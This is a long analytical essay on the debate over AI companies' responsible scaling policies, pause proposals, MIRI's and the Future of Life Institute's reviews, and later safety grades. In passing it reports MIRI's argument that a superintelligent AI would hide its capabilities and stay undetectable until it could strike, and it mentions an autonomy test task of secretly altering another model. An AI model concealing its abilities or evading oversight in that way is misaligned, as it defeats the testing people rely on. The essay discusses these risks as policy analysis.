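One forum reader pointed out that Christiano had made his views public that same day. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that AI developers were not prepared for very powerful AI. They did not understand superhuman models well enough to deploy them without considerable risk, and their security was too weak even to train such models safely. He argued that unless protections improved, developers would have to pause at some point. He thought the safest action "in an ideal world" would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared.

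He thought the current risk was low enough that a company or country could defensibly keep developing AI if it had a good enough plan for noticing and responding to greater danger. He also thought the kind of pause governments chose mattered a great deal. If only Western countries paused large training runs while factories kept making chips, developers might later use the extra chips to catch up quickly, and some work might move to countries with laxer rules. He called the overall effect of such a pause "more ambiguous" than that of a global pause that included hardware.

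Christiano wanted governments to go much further than scaling policies. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. It might require new protections before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones, some of which could take so long to develop that training would pause in practice. Or it might limit how fast the computing power used for training could grow. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about voluntary policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He said he had mostly recommended them where the likely alternative was less action.

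This answers the charge of silence, but it also partly confirms what Leahy and Alfour suspected. Christiano, the main designer of scaling policies, did think an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, and ARC Evals had not mentioned this in its original summary of the case for the policies. But he also thought the policies were defensible. He disagreed with Leahy and Alfour about how dangerous current models were and what a partial pause would do. He had also been open about how worried he was, and the estimates of doom that Control AI played from its truck were his own public statements.

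### What Karnofsky said about a pause

The charge fits Holden Karnofsky better. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. ARC Evals thanked him for help with the "framing and language" of its introduction to the policies, which described them as a middle ground. Several people told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause, and on 27 October he did so in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He began by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister.

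His answer was "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) was between 10% and 90%. He also saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and he did not think adequate protections could be ready in time if it did.

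The pause he described went further than the open letter. Regulation would stop all work worldwide on making AI more capable in general, including work on better training methods and the manufacture of the most useful chips. The pause would end when developers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before they went beyond that point. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades paused, or alternating between pauses and small advances.

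He was much less sure about the pauses that campaigners might actually win. He gave two examples:

- Congress bans training runs above the size of the largest current models, with broad public support, until scientists can convincingly put limits on the risk. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no controls on chips, because of the signal it would send to other countries. He had very little confidence in this judgement.
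- A president imposes a pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement, and the next administration is likely to cancel it. He thought this would be bad. Hardware and methods would keep improving in the meantime, and he worried in general that progress after a failed pause might be faster than if there had been none.

He supported scaling policies because they were also acceptable to people who thought the risks were remote, manageable or less urgent than competition with other countries. In his view, someone who agreed to pause under certain conditions had at least accepted that the world should prepare for a pause, and could add more conditions later. He expected regulation to be necessary and stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. He also thought somebody should be campaigning for a pause.

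Karnofsky also conceded much of what Leahy and Alfour had said about silence. He worried that people might see his lack of active campaigning for a pause as "opposition to outcomes I actually support", and he thought it good for supporters of scaling policies to be open about such views. He had wanted a global pause while working for months on a different policy, and by his own account his public position had been unclear. That is close to the behaviour Leahy and Alfour described, but it is not evidence that he lied for personal gain. He gave reasons for doubting that a campaign would produce the pause he wanted, and a person could sincerely hold them.

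His family's money makes his motives harder to judge. One reader wondered how far it explained why he preferred scaling policies to an immediate pause. The disclosure cannot settle that, but a man trying to protect Anthropic's business would have had little reason to call for a worldwide halt to its main work. Another reader, who had criticised the policies, welcomed his candour and wished ARC Evals and Anthropic had been as clear from the start.

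In a section title, Karnofsky called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. A critic pointed out that everyone he listed was less worried about AI than he was, and that more worried people had objected strongly. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the less worried people, because compromising with those who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Leahy and Alfour had accused the safety community of choosing such a compromise without admitting it.

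## MIRI's review of the companies' safety policies

Leahy and Alfour had named Nate Soares of MIRI as one of the few researchers who openly wanted AI progress to stop. He repeated his call for a stop on 31 October 2023, the day before ministers met at Bletchley Park. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he reviewed the British government's nine requests and the answers from six companies. Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely than he had, gave input. They left out Inflection, which was added to the list late.

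On the first request, responsible capability scaling, Soares wrote: "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now". He thought any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer was unacceptably risky, however carefully a company did it. But he thought it was good that companies had started to write down conditions under which they would pause, and called this a first step towards not advancing at all. Leahy, who also wanted a halt, had dismissed the same policies as "nothing" ten days earlier.

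Soares found most of the other requests reasonable. He thought tests for dangerous abilities were at worst harmless and might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He wanted the security request to add that humanity could not survive if developers kept publishing the weights of ever stronger models.

The government wanted research to "identify and address" emerging risks, and that phrase bothered him because it suggested to him that a company would find a problem, fix it and carry on. He expected that anyone paying careful attention would eventually conclude that the whole modern approach to AI could not safely produce superintelligence, and that developers would have to abandon that approach.

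### The burden of proof

Soares's main objection was that developers scaled by default. Even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster", though a more dignified one than scaling recklessly without admitting the problem. He wanted developers to promise not to scale "unless we really need to", and to list the signs that would show they needed to.

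In a hypothetical case, a company's latest model has passed all its safety tests, and the company wants to train a successor with four times as much computing power. Its researchers cannot explain how the current model reaches its answers, and nobody knows what the successor will be able to do.

| Situation | Under a scaling policy | Under Soares's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The tests found nothing, and nobody urgently needs a stronger model | Train the successor and keep testing | Don't train |
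| The tests found nothing, but some staff doubt that they would catch a real danger | Train, unless the company decides that the doubts count as a warning | Don't train |
| A new test shows that the current model could help to make a bioweapon, and the required protections are missing | Stop until the protections are in place | Don't train |
| Only a stronger model could stop a cyberattack that is already under way | Train if the required protections are in place | Train, if the company had listed this kind of emergency |

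The emergency in the last row is invented, because Soares left the list of conditions blank. This weakens his rule, since a company can interpret "need" very loosely. A developer that feared a more careless competitor could say it needed to keep up, and ARC Evals had already suggested a similar exception. A model can also be badly needed and still be unsafe. Miotti and Wasil deal with this better by requiring a developer to first convince a regulator that the risk is low. Soares offered his rule only as an improvement on current practice, and he wanted an indefinite halt.

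In the comments, readers of the review discussed who should bear the burden of proof. One critic of scaling policies feared that governments would copy them into law and let companies keep scaling until auditors could prove danger. The critic asked ARC Evals to say publicly that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. A defender of Anthropic's policy agreed that this was safer and probably appropriate, but pointed out that developers might be able to get evidence that a larger model is safe only by training it, which the rule would forbid until they had that evidence. Unless smaller models are a good enough guide to larger ones to provide the evidence, the rule amounts to a ban on training larger models, which Soares would not have objected to.

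In a later briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) gave another reason not to rely on tests. It argued that a "wait and see" approach to superintelligence was probably not survivable, because a superintelligent adversary would not reveal its full capabilities and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. If that is right, reassuring test results are least reliable for the most dangerous models. The argument doesn't apply to the models of 2023, which MIRI did not consider an existential threat. A supporter of scaling policies could therefore accept it and still trust the tests for the time being, but would need a way to tell when they had stopped working.

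### The rankings and the Leverhulme scores

Soares wrote that, "on a skim", none of the policies met a minimum standard of "basic sanity", and that all of them would impose huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation. He still ranked them, as did Gray. Reviewers for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had already scored the same six companies by comparing their answers with the 42 practices in the government's guide. They gave two points for each practice a company met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed, so a perfect score was 84.

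| Company | Leverhulme score | Soares's ranking | Gray's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | Joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2, close behind | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3, far behind OpenAI | 3, far behind the leaders |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4, far behind DeepMind |
| Amazon | 58% | 5, far behind Microsoft | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6, far behind Amazon | 6, far behind Amazon |

The reviewers gave Anthropic a B and Meta an F on their scale. In a footnote, Soares wrote that he would give every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others".

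Anthropic received 82% from the Leverhulme reviewers and an F from Soares because they judged different things. The reviewers assessed whether companies were doing what the government had recommended, while Soares assessed whether what they were doing was good enough. He thought the government's list lacked important things, such as independent risk assessments, so even a perfect score would not have satisfied him. The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but they gave half marks for a "maybe", so 82% is a share of the points and Anthropic may have fully met fewer practices than that.

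The different questions also help explain why OpenAI did so much better with Soares and Gray. The Leverhulme reviewers marked OpenAI down because it had not yet published its own scaling policy. Gray gave it credit for admitting that existing ways of controlling AI would not work on superintelligence, and for setting itself four years to find better ones. He thought the plan "wildly unrealistic" but liked that events could prove it wrong. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, another review of the same documents, also ranked OpenAI clearly second.

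Microsoft's score of 75% shows how little a checklist can reveal about catastrophic risk. The company had excellent security but no scaling policy of its own, and referred instead to OpenAI's unfinished one. Only seven of the 42 practices concerned scaling, so a company could fail all seven and still score 83%. Gray noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons, nuclear risks or catastrophes, whereas DeepMind considered that its AI might help someone build a bioweapon. This persuaded Soares, who had at first put Microsoft ahead, to move DeepMind above it. But Gray found DeepMind evasive about AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. When DeepMind described how it monitored the system's use, it wrote about counting the benefits to researchers and did not say whether it checked for people designing harmful proteins.

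All three rankings put Meta last. The Leverhulme reviewers took off most of its points for security and for preventing misuse, because Meta published its models' weights and so had little control over how people used them.

Both reviews relied on what companies wrote about themselves, and both came out within four days of the documents. Gray thought there was little to judge unless a company refused to answer or said something foolish. One company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting a security flaw and another offered $20,000, but he doubted the difference mattered. The Leverhulme reviewers had a similar problem. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague. They concluded that governments needed to regulate and that companies should make publishing scaling policies a particular priority. Soares thought asking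 for such policies was fine but should not be the government's top priority.

### Soares's priorities for governments

MIRI's review lists five steps that Soares thought governments should also take:

1. Set limits on the computing power that AI companies may use and, more generally, on what their models can do.
2. Centralise and monitor chips.
3. Halt the development of better chips indefinitely.
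4. Set up independent assessments of the risk from each company.
5. Prepare a plan for what to do "when we get to the brink".

Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries, who estimate the likelihood and cost of losses for insurers, make the assessments. The panel would estimate the harm that a company's work might do, separately from any benefits, and governments could use the estimate to decide whether to let the company continue. In theory, the company would immediately pay an insurance premium to everyone it put at risk. If the panel put the chance that a project would kill everyone at one in a thousand, and governments valued each life at a million dollars, the premium for eight billion people would be eight trillion dollars. Soares added that a fully correct scheme would also hold money for future people, because otherwise people alive today could sell off the future for too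 little.

Actuaries normally work from records of past losses, and there are none for human extinction. Their estimates of the risk would vary enormously, but with so much at stake, even a low estimate could produce a premium that no company could pay. So the panel might settle whether a company could continue without agreeing on a number. The panel would also free governments from relying on each company's assurance that it was being careful enough, which Soares considered the main point.

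The fifth step addressed a gap in every company's policy. A scaling policy binds only the company that wrote it, so if tests gave a warning and the leading companies announced that they could not safely go on, small research groups only a little way behind would still create the danger. Soares wanted governments to plan for this in advance, and had not seen others discussing it much.

He left research on aligning AI with human intentions off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He preferred investment in enhancing human intelligence or in whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He also considered Miotti and Wasil's suggestion of making developers demonstrate that they understood how their models worked before scaling them, but decided that this would be too difficult for a regulator to enforce, and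 probably not worth pursuing if it interfered with a complete halt.

### Whether Anthropic's policy would ever stop training

Soares leaned towards ranking Anthropic first, mainly because it seemed to take ASL-4, a danger level it had not yet defined, more seriously than OpenAI did. The critic in the comments argued that without that definition, the policy had no condition that would really stop the company.

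Before scaling past the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic had to implement its ASL-3 security and define ASL-4. Another forum reader observed that Anthropic already knew how to provide the security, so it could complete the checklist and continue scaling. The reader added that the company could meet the ASL-4 condition with a blog post that defined the level and promised an improved version of its existing methods. A firm commitment would require a result that Anthropic might fail to achieve, such as solving a particular research problem to an outside judge's satisfaction, or building security that would cost a government at least a specified amount to break.

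The defender replied that a conditional pause was meant to work this way. A company that meets the standard early never has to stop, which rewards it for preparing its protections in time. The defender agreed that the ASL-4 part was an IOU and expected a dispute, once it was published, over whether Anthropic had got it right. Ideally, the defender said, an independent body would by then be setting the standards and Anthropic would sign up to them. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue, also described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions, and judged this "probably ok-ish".

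The two agreed about what the document said but not about whether to call it a commitment to pause. The critic was right that if the company can always meet a condition for continuing, it has only promised to do some work first, though that work could take longer than planned. Bettors on a prediction market put the chance that the security requirements would make Anthropic pause for at least a month at 35%, and the critic conceded that the requirements might be more concrete than they had seemed. Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, praised the company's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, which made any pause easier to believe in.

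Later events mostly supported the critic. Anthropic changed its original commitment on ASL-4, and when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one journalist suggested that it had abandoned an early promise. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic attributed its change of approach to "a collective action problem", since the risk to society depends on what many developers do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. One is that developers should, at certain capability thresholds, give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This is close to the burden of proof the critic had asked for in 2023, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it regardless of what its competitors do. It still promises some protections unconditionally, including at least ASL-3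 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped devise scaling policies in 2023, defends the revision and presents the changes as lessons from design flaws. Its author had always thought of the original policy as a first version, but many readers in 2023 had understood it as something firmer. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* criticised the company for presenting the policy in a way that misled the safety community, but also credited it with encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies.

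### From the TIME article to a draft treaty

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, though he expected no state to agree. Soares's review came after that article but before MIRI began asking governments for such a halt, which it was doing by the end of the year.

MIRI first did so in milder terms, in a statement that its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, submitted to a US Senate forum on 29 November (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). Bourgon named Anthropic's scaling policy as an example of voluntary action and argued that companies had an almost insurmountable financial incentive to keep going even when their models posed severe risks. He asked for a new office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. In the meantime, he suggested, the government could require companies to test for dangerous abilities and could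 empower its new AI Safety Institute to stop a project in an emergency. He pointed out that a recent presidential order required developers to report their test results but did not clearly require them to run any tests, which gave them a reason not to test. Internationally, he wanted a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

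In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its technical research. It had become more pessimistic that researchers would learn to control superhuman AI in time. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than it expected, and Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most-read page for a week. MIRI described the halt that article called for as the minimum governments would need to do. If they were not willing, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. It admitted that such efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented, saying she thought MIRI could contribute more in the longer run through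 research and that she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next few years.

Like a scaling policy, an off switch leaves the decision to stop until later. But governments would control the switch, and it would work on every developer, including the small groups that Soares worried about. MIRI's later research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed that governments build the switch first and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt.

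In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some kinds of research. The research restrictions matter because better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same computing power, which would gradually weaken a limit on scale alone. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

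MIRI has since tried to create that will by appealing directly to the public. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with a film intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". rcc welcomes the spending but doubts that the film will persuade newcomers, because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why superintelligence would kill anyone.

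## The Future of Life Institute's scorecard and rival standard

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter, published its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) on 30 October, the day before Soares published his review and in time for the Bletchley summit. The document, which the institute last updated on 6 November, compared Anthropic's policy with sixteen other plans for governing AI. It also proposed a rival standard that borrowed Anthropic's danger levels but gave governments the decisions that Anthropic had kept for itself.

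The Future of Life Institute had sent the British government its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) in September. The recommendations called for compulsory audits, licences for large training runs and "hard law where appropriate". They also suggested asking companies to submit their safety plans before the summit, much as Donelan then did, and recommended Christiano as an expert on auditing. So the institute didn't object to companies writing such plans, but it wanted governments to go further.

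### Seventeen proposals and twelve criteria

The scorecard gave each proposal a tick or a cross on twelve criteria. The proposals ranged from a case for letting AI succeed humanity, which got no ticks, to Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which got all twelve.

| Criterion | Anthropic's RSP | Institute's own policy | PauseAI's proposal | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific safety measures, even if not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
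| Registration of AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party safety audits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical limits on risk | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal liability for harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on computing power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No exemption for open-source models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No exemption for large language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
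| No exemption for military AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International regulator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No call to replace humans with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ticks** | **5** | **11** | **11** | **12** |

The institute printed no totals, but it arranged the proposals roughly from fewest ticks to most. This encourages readers to compare them by counting ticks, which gives every criterion the same weight.

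The six criteria from registration to computing limits came under the heading of binding regulation, and Anthropic failed all of them. No company policy could do well there, because a company can't pass laws. Anthropic could have invited outside auditors or set itself a numerical risk limit, but it couldn't create a register or a liability rule. The institute said it had focused on enforceable requirements because it expected competition to make voluntary ones insufficient. That may be right, but the scorecard is based on that assumption, so it isn't evidence for it.

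Most of the crosses on the scorecard were accurate. Anthropic had written that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and it mentioned external audits only in a guess about what ASL-4 might require.

Some of Anthropic's ticks meant little. Sixteen of the seventeen proposals met the criterion of not calling for humanity's replacement. A company that sells a language model and keeps its weights private also loses nothing by not exempting language models or open-source models. Counting the three exemption criteria as one and dropping the replacement criterion would lower Anthropic's score from 5 out of 12 to 2 out of 9.

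The institute's scorecard also left out what Anthropic's policy did best. It had no criteria for testing for dangerous abilities, scheduling those tests, protecting model weights, or naming a person responsible for compliance (Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who reported to the board every quarter). It also had no criterion for whether anyone had adopted the proposal. With those five criteria added, Anthropic would have 10 ticks out of 17 and Yudkowsky would still have 12. His article called for a halt and proposed no system of audits or liability, so the institute seems to have credited a ban with requirements that the ban would make unnecessary. The scorecard also had no criterion for a promise to stop training, which was the main thing a scaling policy offered people who wanted a pause.

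Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic 82% for following the British government's guide to safety practices, but on the scorecard the guide got the same five ticks as Anthropic's policy.

### The Safety Standards Policy, level by level

The institute's own Safety Standards Policy took its first three levels from Anthropic and filled in the fourth, which Anthropic had left undefined. A model reaches a level if it meets either the computing or the ability trigger.

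| Level | Computing power used in training | Ability | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No trigger | Negligible potential for harm | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | No trigger | Early, unreliable signs of dangerous ability | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 operations | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | The national authority approves a safety plan | The authority in each country of use approves an assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
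| ASL-4 | 10^27 operations | Could enable artificial general intelligence | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its safety requirements |

The developer of a model at ASL-2 or above would be liable for harm to which the model contributed, even if someone had stolen the weights. The institute modelled the approvals on the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes a company show that a drug is safe before selling it. Until an international agency existed, any ASL-4 system would need the approval of the UN Security Council. Each of the council's five permanent members has a veto, so an American company would need the consent of China and Russia.

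The institute used computing power to decide which rules applied but set no maximum, so it gave its own policy a cross for computing limits. Miotti and Wasil's cap of 10^24 operations would have barred most developers from training a model with even a hundredth of the computing power that triggered the institute's ASL-3 rules, whereas the institute would have allowed much larger models with approval.

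At ASL-3 the institute required developers to calculate the probability of various harms, including from deliberate attacks, but it did not say how low the probability had to be. IAPS, a think tank that compared government guidance with company policies, later suggested figures in *Responsible Scaling*. For example, a company might class a model as ASL-4 if its annual risk before any protections exceeded one in ten thousand, and as ASL-3 if it exceeded one in a million. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked with the institute, wanted a far stricter limit. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him asking for proof that the annual risk of losing control of AI was no more than one in a hundred million. He said companies admitted that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and could not justify those numbers.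 Without a reliable way to estimate the risk, a regulator could not tell whether a model met either limit.

### Whether anyone could supply the proof

The institute demanded formal verification at ASL-4. A developer would have to state precisely what its model must always do and prove mathematically that it does. The requirements would cover cybersecurity, controllability, a kill-switch that nobody could remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use.

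No developer could have done this in 2023. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced models would behave, though further work might.

Proofs have since become much easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, with a model proposing steps and a conventional program rejecting the wrong ones. But the checking program cannot detect that someone has written down the wrong requirement. A requirement such as "only these staff accounts may read the weights" is precise enough to prove, but nobody knows how to state several of the institute's requirements, such as "aligned with human values", that precisely.

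Developers could meet part of the demand. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for access controls and for keeping AI agents inside approved systems, though it accepts that verification can't remove all risk. The kill-switch demand is harder to meet, because a thief who copied the weights could run them with software that lacked the switch.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on verification, in which some cases contain more information than a given proof system can handle, however much computing power is available. This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a developer needs a proof for only one model and can design that model with the proof in mind. A regulator can also refuse a model that nobody can prove safe, even if it is safe.

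For now, the top level amounts to a ban on deploying such models, but a developer may train them if the international agency approves a safety plan. The institute did not say whether deployment included a company's own use of a model, as it did under Anthropic's policy. A developer might therefore have built a model capable of expert-level work in every field and used it internally without the proof required for deployment.

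### One model under both schemes

Suppose Anthropic has tested a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model fell just short of triggering the ASL-3 tests. The company now wants to use the same methods to train a successor with five times as many operations, 2 × 10^26.

Under its own policy, Anthropic can start training the new model at once. It must test the model when training has used four times as much compute as the previous model, or 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic aims for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. The previous model almost triggered them, so the dangerous level should be about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The new model would be at two-thirds of that level when tested and slightly below it when finished.

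The evidence would include a test of whether the model can act on its own. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One was to secretly alter another language model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday. The model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks triggers the ASL-3 requirements.

Under the institute's policy, the model is in ASL-3 before training begins, because it exceeds 10^26 operations.

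| Stage | Anthropic's policy | Institute's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company decides to begin | The US authority must first approve a safety plan |
| During training | The company tests the model and may continue while the tests run | The company follows the approved plan |
| A test gives a warning | The company pauses unless its ASL-3 protections and its definition of ASL-4 are ready | The policy has no separate rule |
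| No test gives a warning | The company may release the model under ASL-2 rules | The model still needs a numerical risk assessment |
| Release | The company decides | The authority in each country of use decides |
| Someone uses the model to cause harm | The policy has no liability rule | The developer is liable |

The institute's scheme needlessly delays a harmless model, but only that scheme gives an outsider the chance to stop a model whose dangers Anthropic's tests miss. Anthropic's calculation also assumes that the company knows where the dangerous level lies and that a model's abilities grow smoothly between tests.

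Anthropic's scheme works better for a small but dangerous model. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would reach the institute's ASL-3 only through its abilities, which nobody can measure before training. The developer would register it as ASL-2 and start training, and the audits would come only before deployment. Anthropic's tests could detect the danger during training.

### "Let's not pause AI"

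The institute wanted an immediate pause on all AI systems that did not meet these rules while governments wrote them into law. Yet it ended the document with "let's not pause AI", proposing instead to stop training ever-larger models until they met reasonable safety standards.

It distinguished commercial AI from "AGI pursuit". Commercial AI meant anything already useful, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and language models that help people work. AGI pursuit meant trying to build systems that could make humans economically obsolete. The institute argued that society could have the benefits of commercial AI without rushing into AGI pursuit.

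The distinction is hard to apply to the companies it was about, because the same large language model can be both a commercial product and a step towards AGI. The distinction also doesn't match the pause the institute demanded. Anthropic classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, and under the institute's rules an ASL-2 model needed an audit by the authorities of every country where it was available. Read literally, the pause would have taken chatbots off the market until those audits took place, but the closing passage suggests the institute meant to stop only larger models.

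The March letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. The institute now named conditions for ending the pause instead, as Hubinger had urged pause advocates to do two weeks earlier. It wanted governments to decide whether a developer had met them, whereas Hubinger was willing to begin with companies' own commitments.

### From grading proposals to grading companies

The Bletchley Declaration contained no binding requirements, and a year later the Future of Life Institute began grading AI companies. It published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* on 11 December 2024. Seven outside experts, including Russell and Bengio, assessed six companies on 42 indicators. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with a C and Meta last with an F.

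The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. It assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven reviewers then graded the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

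| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D- |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, and the grade was still listed as a C+ in the report's text.

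The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic had added an appendix on commitments related to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it. In a comment published with the grades, Russell said companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. That overstates Anthropic's position, because the company still promised some protections whatever its competitors did.

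The retreat barely affected Anthropic's grades. The Future of Life Institute gave the company's safety framework a C+ in December 2025 and a B- in July 2026. The reviewers considered it the most detailed of any company's, which seems to have outweighed the lost promise. In 2023 the institute had presented Anthropic's policy as a weaker alternative to law, but by July 2026 it was telling companies without a safety framework to publish one, and it wanted Anthropic to restore a voluntary promise for which it had given no credit in the scorecard.

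### Objections to the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute had long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers shared its concerns. The institute's 2023 recommendations to the British government opened with a quotation from Russell. Reviewers with these views probably gave lower grades overall, but it is less clear why they would favour one company over another. The institute said it had chosen reviewers without conflicts of interest, and for the first edition it had preferred academics to people from industry.

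Two of the 37 indicators rewarded companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it had organised in October 2025. Both were among the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, going from the lowest to the highest grade on both would raise a company's overall score by about 0.14. That would have restored OpenAI's C+ but not changed the order of the top four.

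Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalised companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This may explain some of its low marks on misuse, but not its lack of a safety framework, which a company can publish whether or not it publishes weights.

Google DeepMind complained to TIME in 2025 that recent ratings had not counted all of its safety work. The institute partly conceded the point, acknowledging that reviewers often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one because companies control what they disclose, and that it could not verify what they did disclose. OpenAI responded more generally to the December 2025 edition, saying that it "rigorously" tests its models and shares its safety frameworks (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*).

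The choice of criteria also affected the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored only companies' written frameworks, on 65 criteria, and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Index ranked Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, partly because it also counted research and testing. A company that matched the best existing practice on every one of the paper's criteria would have scored only 54%, so the institute was not alone in giving low grades.

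John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, objected to judging all uses of AI alike. In a comment for CfAA (2024), the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, he said the first edition's low grades were unsurprising, because companies tested models after building them instead of designing them to be safe. But he thought testing was the only realistic approach for general-purpose chatbots. For AI that controls aircraft or cars, he wanted layers of conventional protection that did not rely on AI.

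Tegmark told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that answered the survey. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Fortune (2025) had counted five of eight the previous December, and xAI had since stopped answering. Filling in a survey takes a company little effort, and four of the five that answered in 2026 were the ones that had weakened their promises to pause.

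## Calls to rename the policies or reject them outright

The Future of Life Institute kept Anthropic's danger levels and objected mainly to who made the decisions. Other critics objected first to the name "responsible scaling policy". In October 2023 Joe Collman, a safety researcher, compared it with "responsible fishing policy" in a comment under Hubinger's essay. That phrase suggests that people can fish responsibly and will keep fishing. The policies' name likewise suggests that companies can responsibly make AI more capable and will keep doing so, and campaigners for a pause disputed both points.

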